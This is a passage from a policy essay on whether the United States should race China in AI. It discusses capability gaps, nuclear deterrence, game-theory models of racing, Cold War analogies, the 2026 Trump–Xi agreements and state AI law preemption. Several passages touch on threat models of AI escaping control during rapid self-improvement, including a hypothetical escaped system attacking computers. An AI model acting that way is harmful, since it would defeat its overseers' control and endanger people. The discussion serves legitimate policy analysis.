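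The gap also depends on the skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so 20 times on average. The Decoder notes that this weakness fits the accusation that Moonshot distilled an American model. A model that learns from another's answers may do well on the kinds of tasks those answers cover and badly on others.

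Some widely quoted figures give the gap between the best US and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index compared the models by their scores on Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers (Fortune, 2026). The gap was 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% and called it a record low. A percentage gap in Arena scores means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing how good any of the models was.

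The most recent figures suggest that the American lead has grown. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model scored 18 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. Some of the change is due to a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But in little more than a month the top American score had risen by 7 points and the top Chinese score by 1. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

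China has been a few months to about a year behind for most of three years, and the gap has narrowed at some times and widened at others. If this pattern continued, the country in second place would get most new capabilities within a year or so. Coming second would be a lasting disaster only if a lead of a few months came to matter much more than it does now.

### Could a few months become a large lead?

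The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a durable one. They accept that this might happen, but only if each improvement makes the next one come faster.

Suppose two countries follow the same path in AI development, one six months behind the other. Suppose also that AI capability, on some scale, takes 12 months to double at first, and that better AI then halves the time for each further doubling, to six months, then three. When the leader finishes its first doubling, its systems are 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. Ten and a half months later, when it finishes its fourth, they are 4.8 times as capable. About five weeks after that, when it finishes its sixth, they are nearly 17 times as capable.

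Each doubling might instead take twice as long as the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. The leader's advantage would then shrink from 1.4 times to 1.2 times by the second doubling and 1.1 times by the third, even though the rival would still be six months behind.

Chips or electricity might also run short partway through. If growth accelerates as in the first case but returns to one doubling a year after the leader's fourth doubling, the leader's advantage peaks at 4.8 times. Six months later, the rival has been through the same acceleration and the ratio is back to 1.4. Arbel and Tokson expect something like this. They think that returns will diminish, that hardware, industrial capacity and power will be the final limits, and that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems start to improve themselves. The leader would still have a very large advantage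 for some months, and much would depend on what it could do in that time.

A chip shortage, however, would hurt China more than the United States, which has about seven times as much compute and could keep accelerating for longer before it ran short. The shortage would make a runaway lead less likely, but it would also make an ordinary lead harder for China to close. An electricity shortage would hurt the United States more, because China builds power plants faster.

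By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model Claude had risen from under 1% to 26%, and that an average OpenAI researcher's AI agents did 5.7 working days' worth of work a day, up from half a day. But if AI did 26% of a fixed body of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The largest acceleration would come only as AI took over the last of the work that people do, so modest gains now do not rule out a far larger speedup later.

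Some of those bottlenecks remain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. The overall trend is also ambiguous. On Epoch's index, the frontier rose in a straight line after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas an explosion would bend the line upward. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was above the line, but a single model cannot show that the trend has changed.

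Many experts think an explosion is possible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts considered what would happen once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of that point.

An intelligence explosion would also create a problem for the winner. A decisive strategic advantage requires someone to control the AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster systems improve themselves, the more likely people are to lose that control. Alexander reaches the same conclusion in the Astral Codex Ten post, because developers would have no chance to correct one version before a vastly stronger one replaced it. He thinks people who dismiss worries about alignment because AI is an ordinary technology cannot also insist on winning no matter what, since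 winning is that important only if AI is extraordinary. Someone could avoid this dilemma by expecting AI progress to accelerate slowly enough to control but fast enough for the leader to dominate a rival. That is possible, but it is a narrower prediction than the slogans about winning suggest.

### From better models to military power

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would allow Chinese projects to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States has to keep pace with China but thinks Amodei leaves out several steps. He asks what exactly a country would lead in, since one might have the best model for mathematics while another had better robots or more AI at work in its factories. A country also needs minerals, components, energy, engineers and trained military units to turn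 a good model into a fleet of drones.

China is strong in several of these. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web. An American lead in models therefore would not guarantee a lead in drones. A Chinese lead in models could also be more dangerous than an American lead of the same size, because China has more factories to use it in.

Prasad and Welch draw on the economic history of the Second World War. Germany and Japan had better forces and some better weapons in the early years, but the Allies had larger economies and eventually overwhelmed them. Prasad and Welch conclude that the United States needs transformative AI first, because it could make a country's economy grow much faster. The example also suggests that a lead of a few months in quality matters less than what a country can produce over several years.

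Cyber attack is different because it needs no factories. Bauschard himself says China would have a serious strategic advantage if it had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect, counter or recover from the attacks. A lead in AI models probably turns into power most directly in cyber attack, and the United States had a large lead in the 2026 tests.

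Advocates of racing often assume that once AI reaches some level of capability, whoever has it can defeat everyone with weaker AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. If the levels were numbered, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would then need a wide lead, and a rival that saw the gap growing would have strong reasons to steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

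If the United States or China came second, it would still have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner doubts that these would protect it. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise the weapons and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so hackers could not easily disable them.

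A simple calculation supports Fearon's side, because a few surviving warheads can deter an attack. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and its enemy has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the enemy would need a chance of more than 99.96% for each one. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of independence. A sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would expose all of them at once, and people who expect superintelligence expect discoveries of that kind.

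Fearon has also asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to rely completely on deterrence, but it doesn't show how likely deterrence is to fail.

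If deterrence held, the winner could not safely conquer a nuclear power that came second. The winner might still prevail in a war over Taiwan, take over markets or steal secrets. Countries without nuclear weapons would be much more exposed unless an ally protected them, so coming second could be far worse for Japan or Brazil than for the United States.

### Does it matter who wins?

Many people think that if the winner could dominate everyone after all, it would matter enormously whether the winner was a democracy. They fear, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, that an authoritarian state would spread human-rights abuses, abolish free elections and make totalitarian control permanent. A democracy might leave other countries alone or help them become democratic. People elsewhere could not vote in American elections, but they might benefit from American courts, newspapers and opposition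 parties that could object to how the government treated them. The Chinese government's detention of Uyghurs in camps is a reason to fear what it would do with power over people who could not resist.

Alexander doubts that the difference would be so great. He argues in the Astral Codex Ten post that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler with superintelligence would have no revolt to fear. There would also be so much wealth that letting everyone live well would cost the ruler almost nothing. Alexander thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet the low standard of not being sadists, so a preference among them should not be weighed against humanity's chance of survival.

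Alexander's argument is too optimistic about rulers' motives. Governments also persecute people because of ideology, and a ruler who thought a religion was harmful might suppress it even without fearing a revolt. Fear of revolt also restrains rulers, and Aschenbrenner worries that robot armies would remove that restraint. Alexander's argument works better as a comparison, since even a large difference between two rulers could matter less than whether anyone survived to live under either.

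Others fear any single holder of such power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse of AI by the state or small group that controls it among the possible catastrophes. They also mention the danger that its makers could lock in their own values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been. Bauschard observes that Amodei expects AI to transform science and work but assumes, when discussing China, that familiar states will still control AI. By then the American government might no longer be bound by the checks that make people trust it more than the Chinese government.

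A democracy would also have to do something drastic to make its advantage permanent, such as using a superweapon against a peaceful competitor. Arbel and Tokson call this a "moral abomination" that would shatter alliances and probably provoke escalation. A government willing to do it would already have given up some of the restraint that made its victory seem preferable.

These worries make an American win less valuable, but still better than a Chinese one. In an invented example, a world that nobody dominates scores 0 and permanent Chinese domination scores −100. The example assumes that American domination would be harmless if democratic checks survived and as bad as Chinese domination if they failed, with a 30% chance of failure. An American win then has an expected score of −30. That is 70 points better than a Chinese win, which is a strong reason to prefer it, but 30 points worse than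 a world in which neither country can dominate the other.

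## Is China racing, and does racing back make a country safer?

Neither the United States nor China can keep the world free of a dominant power on its own. The American case for racing therefore depends on what China is trying to do and how it reacts to American actions. If China is already racing as hard as it can, American restraint might only help it win, but if it is not, an American race could start the contest Americans fear losing.

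### What China's plans aim for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race talk, argued in a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that China was not racing to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

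Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke set out much of the evidence in The Wire China the same year. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy could rely less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

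Official plans fit this account. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI across industries. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI, but only to state that China will explore its "development paths". The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

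A government with a secret AGI project would have good reason to leave it out of its published plans, but the project would still need an enormous amount of compute at one site or under one authority. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute.

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The Chinese developer Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Still, spending is weaker evidence of China's aims than the lack of a central project, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer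 that betting everything on compute would make no sense for developers with fewer chips and less capital. Those developers might choose differently if they had more of both.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still move between countries, and companies still release many frontier models openly. They think all of this would be unlikely in a real race to AGI. China's government supports open release, and a state that expected its best models to bring world domination would hardly let anyone download them. But open release also wins users and goodwill abroad, which helps a country in second place, so China might drop the policy if it took the lead.

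### Signs that China wants the frontier too

Researchers at CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but they think the Chinese state is backing AGI as well. They say it supports several routes to AGI instead of relying on large language models. These include AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI, and CSET reports that city-wide work to combine it with practical applications has already begun.

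This weakens one of the arguments based on official plans. If Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from robots and machines working in the economy, a strategy to put AI into factories could also be a strategy to reach AGI, even if the term never appears in it.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The four American tech giants together plan to spend about twelve times that amount in a single year.

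CSET's evidence shows that China wants AGI and is willing to pay for research, but not that its leaders expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage or are hurrying to get that advantage before the United States does. A country can want a technology and fund research into it without racing for it. Many governments fund fusion research, for example, without believing that the first country to build a working reactor will rule the others.

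Some of the evidence from 2025 may also be out of date. Since then, Kimi K3 has come close to the best American models on some tests, and American companies have begun to hand a substantial part of AI research to AI. Chinese advisers who thought in 2025 that AGI was a distant prospect may have changed their minds. Even so, in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also doubted that Washington was consistently racing, since it had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

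The evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has not begun an all-out national effort to build AGI first. Its companies want to reach the frontier, and its government funds AGI research. American technology companies, which had much to gain from talk of a race, often described something closer to an all-out effort. The Chinese government could still change course quickly, and outsiders might not notice right away.

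### The security dilemma

American policy could change China's course. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants a fight. The dilemma arises because a state can use the same data centre to design medicines or weapons, and a rival cannot be sure which it will do.

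There is a little direct evidence of this. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention other obstacles to cooperation, including the exclusion of Chinese institutions from an international network of AI safety institutes and American trade restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This doesn't show how Xi Jinping reacted, but it suggests that American talk of winning weakens the Chinese officials and scientists whom Americans worried about safety most want to succeed.

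AI may make the dilemma worse than it was with missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that people can count planes and missiles, but even experts can measure AI capability only imprecisely. Each government may therefore overestimate its rival's progress, or its own chances in a war. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might also attack first. States have fought preventive wars for this reason, although Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something as apparently harmless as training software. They think the danger would be greater if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

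If this is right, racing can make a country less safe even while it stays ahead.

### Why racing can look like the only sensible choice

Advocates of racing commonly answer that China will race whatever the United States does, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes. They have a better argument from game theory, which works even if China might hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this argument, present it in a table. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for the United States, and the second is how good it is for China.

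| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose China holds back. The United States gets a payoff of 3 if it does the same and 4 if it races, since it then wins unopposed. If China races, the United States gets 0 if it holds back and 2 if it races. Racing is better either way, so an American president does not need to know what China will do, and a Chinese leader can reason the same way. Both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how two governments could both regret a race and still be unable to stop.

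Whether a country should race depends on the payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise in three steps. They first cut the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe. Racing is still better than holding back alone, which is worth 0. They then cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country that gets to AGI first may not be able to dominate the other. They say racing then stops being the dominant strategy, but this second change makes little difference by itself. A country that is certain its rival will hold back now gets 3 whether or not it races, and a country with any doubt still does better to race.

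Only the last step changes the answer. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because two countries that hold back can also cooperate on safety and reduce the risk of war. Someone who expects little from cooperation with Beijing will not accept that increase.

There is another way to reach the same result. An AI that escapes human control is dangerous whether or not a rival was racing too, so the risk of catastrophe should also reduce the value of racing alone. Suppose this brings it down to 2, while mutual restraint stays at 3:

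| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and to hunt a hare if the other doesn't. Likewise, the United States now does best to hold back if China holds back (a payoff of 3 instead of 2) and to race if China races (1 instead of 0).

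Restraint is the better choice for the United States if the probability that China also holds back, p, is more than 50%. On average, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs of 5, 1, 3 and 0, the same calculation gives a threshold of one in three.

A hawk can accept that the game is a stag hunt and still want to race. If China's victory would mean permanent domination, 0 is too high a score for holding back alone. If that score is −3 and the other numbers in the second table stay the same, the United States needs to be more than 80% sure of Chinese restraint for holding back to be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their exact numbers, only on the order of the outcomes. But a president who knows only the order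 cannot work out whether a 60% chance of Chinese restraint is good enough.

These tables also treat China's choice as fixed, but China can see much of what the United States does and respond. It might be certain to race if the United States does, but hold back with probability p if the United States doesn't. In the original prisoner's dilemma, racing would then get the United States 2, and restraint would get it 3p on average. So even with the payoffs that hawks prefer, restraint is better if p is more than two-thirds.

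Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on this influence, and they take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They discuss one way to influence a rival, a deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing it. This could slow a race for a while. But better security might block hacking and leave only missile strikes, and a state might bomb the wrong data centre or fail to realise that its rival's threat was serious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether the proposal would reduce or increase the risk of nuclear war, and they prefer cooperation.

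### Racing to the precipice

The tables allow only two choices, but a developer in a hurry can be anywhere from slightly to extremely careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how careless competing teams would choose to be.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, and loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster in this example is 80%.

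A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

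The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. A higher μ makes disaster less likely, because cutting corners gains a team little when skill decides the race. Disaster is least likely when the teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks.

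In the model, when every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. At full enmity (a value of 1), a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead allows a country to be careful. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and doesn't require anyone to build faster.

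The model leaves out a good deal. Teams cannot invest in more capability, so they can race only by taking less care. They also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing technology or merging projects could reduce the danger. And when e is 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than a hated rival's success, which hardly fits a disaster that kills everyone.

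### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues removed that last limit in May 2026. In their model, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states and can be far worse than defeat. The result depends on the cost of catastrophe, the capability gap between the states, the advantage of winning, and how uncertain everyone is about whether superintelligence is feasible.

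In a simplified example with invented odds, two equally capable states value a safe win at 1, defeat at 0 and catastrophe at −C. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it has an 80% chance.

If both states pause, each has an expected value of 0.5, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state that races alone has a 68% chance of a safe win and a 12% chance of catastrophe, so its expected value is 0.68 − 0.12C, where C is how bad it considers catastrophe on the same scale. If C is above 1.5, racing alone is worse than both pausing, so the state has no reason to race while its rival pauses.

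It may still race if its rival does. When both race, each expects 0.425 − 0.15C, while a state that pauses alone expects 0.2 − 0.12C. Pausing alone lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, since the rival will probably win and create most of the same danger. Pausing alone is better only when C is above 7.5.

Below 1.5, both states race, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above 7.5, each state pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between 1.5 and 7.5 is Trust, another stag hunt, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Their fourth world, Subversion, requires the states to be unequal. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

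They also find that a moratorium is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. In the example, if the loser kept 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds would fall to 0.75 and about 5. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed.

So self-interest can lead states to a moratorium, but only if they fear catastrophe enough. This result depends heavily on the 15% figure, which is a judgement Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In those surveys, the median forecast for human extinction was often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. A government that put the risk at 1% would need a much higher C before it paused.

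Whether leaders race depends on how dangerous they believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing as experts and the public become more worried. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which conducted that polling and campaigns for such a ban, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. But presidents may not share voters' fears. Trump called AI takeover a hoax in September 2026. In the model, a leader with that belief would race, because he sees no risk of catastrophe to weigh against winning.

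### The German bomb and the missile gap

Two twentieth-century races suggest how governments behave when they are unsure about a rival. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard and other refugees from Europe urged the United States to study atomic weapons because they feared that Nazi Germany would build them first. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission the year before. By 1942 Germany had given up on making a bomb in time for the war, but the Americans didn't know that.

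In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the German threat had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August, although Japan had no prospect of building one.

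Starting the project may still have been right, as a precaution by a country that could not tell whether a murderous enemy was building a decisive weapon. The trouble came later, when the original reason disappeared and the project continued for new ones, such as ending the war with Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Anyone who defers other priorities until a rival is no longer a threat should expect to find new reasons to keep deferring them. The American bomb also gave Stalin an urgent reason to build his own. With help from stolen American designs, the Soviet Union built one and tested it in 1949.

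As *Are you really in a race?* recounts, the second race began when the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. A month later, the Gaither Report warned the US government of a "missile gap". In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in operation in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962, but by 1961 the Americans had observed only four.

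The analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build such missiles, but wrong to think it was building as many as it could. Soviet boasting made the mistake worse, because Nikita Khrushchev had reason to make his country look strong. People who infer from good Chinese models that China is racing to superintelligence risk the same mistake, since a Chinese executive also has reason to announce a bold roadmap to investors.

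John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was on the wrong side of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States continued its build-up after learning that the Soviet Union had few missiles, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, let Soviet leaders know in a speech that the United States had discovered their weakness. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for it, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. By 1970, after a decade of American racing to close the supposed gap, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, as Americans had feared in 1957.

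In the mid-1960s American analysts made the opposite mistake and repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so the history does not support a general rule that a rival is weaker than it looks. It does support spending heavily to find out how strong a rival is, since satellite photographs settled the question and cost far less than 1,000 missiles.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

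Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. Their governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for example, a quick explanation through the incident channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident.

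Accounts differ on how firm the agreement was. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) described it as a plan to discuss a mechanism for reporting incidents, and quoted the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the summit produced "no specific new AI developments". Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

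Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle what the term meant. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

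Trump refused to go further. Euronews summarized the division between them in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington had also tightened its limits on advanced chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi's position counts against the claim that Beijing won't even discuss restraint. It doesn't prove good intentions, since a country that is behind has an interest in rules that hold back the country ahead.

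None of the agreements slows the race. A promise to keep a human involved in military decisions covers how armies use AI, so both countries can honor it while building more capable systems as fast as they like.

### Could either side check?

A promise to slow down would be much harder to trust. The two governments would need ways to verify that each was keeping its word, and the original prisoner's dilemma shows how reliable those would have to be. Suppose both countries have agreed to hold back, and one considers cheating. If it succeeds, it gets 4. If the other side catches it in time and starts racing too, it gets 2. If the probability of being caught in time is d, cheating yields 4 − 2d on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so cheating is the better choice only if d is below 50%.

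The required probability of catching a cheater in time rises with the prize. If racing alone were worth 10, because the winner could dominate the world, cheating would be worthwhile unless that probability was at least 87.5%. An agreement not to race is therefore hard to enforce if countries believe the prize is that large, which is also the belief that makes a race so alarming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions to make cheating less attractive, but concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

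Training the most capable AI models takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, and this helps inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may remain true for some time, although better algorithms could eventually let developers do the same work in smaller and less visible places. Finding a data centre is also easier than finding out what its chips are doing, and inspectors who went inside to check might learn commercial or military secrets. Researchers are looking for ways to confirm that a country is obeying the rules while revealing as little else as possible.

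The promise about military AI would be even harder to check. A drone that needs human approval for each strike can look identical to one that does not, and its owner could switch modes with a software update.

Joint research on AI safety avoids much of this problem. If American and Chinese scientists find a better way to keep AI under control, each country can use it without knowing whether the other has. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of collaboration might succeed even if more ambitious agreements fail, and that it would make whoever reached superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. One drawback is that some methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, which could benefit a rival too. But joint research would not require either country to stop, or to trust the other to stop. Trump turned down this sort of cooperation soon after the September summit.

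## What has been asked to wait, and how much would it slow AI?

Whatever China intends, deferring another priority helps the United States only if that priority would slow American AI. Politicians and companies have used the race as an argument against AI safety laws, environmental rules, limits on data centres and payments to authors. These priorities differ greatly in how much they could slow AI. Some cost developers money, others delay them, and a few compete with data centres for electricity.

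### The fight over state safety laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That month, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson also quote a technology lobbyist's complaint that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down, and advertisements warning against letting China "get the upper hand". Supporters cut the ban to five years, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* recounts. Trump urged Congress to try again that November, partly through the annual defence bill, but the second attempt also failed.

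Trump then acted alone, signing the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on 11 December. In it, he wrote that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win the race. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny states with laws on that list some of the money left over from a programme to extend broadband. At the signing, Trump said companies could forget about building in the United States if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

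The order is a deferral in the strict sense because the campaign against state laws would continue "until such a national standard exists". In 2025, 38 states adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), whose members opposed overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or a state gave way. A state that kept its law risked losing the broadband money, which is unrelated to the pace of AI development.

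Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to write the missing national standard. Their draft of June 2026 would have restricted state laws for three years in exchange for requiring frontier developers to disclose more, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A federal law like this changes who regulates AI companies, but blocking state laws without passing one leaves nobody regulating them in the meantime.

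### From deregulation to a voluntary accord

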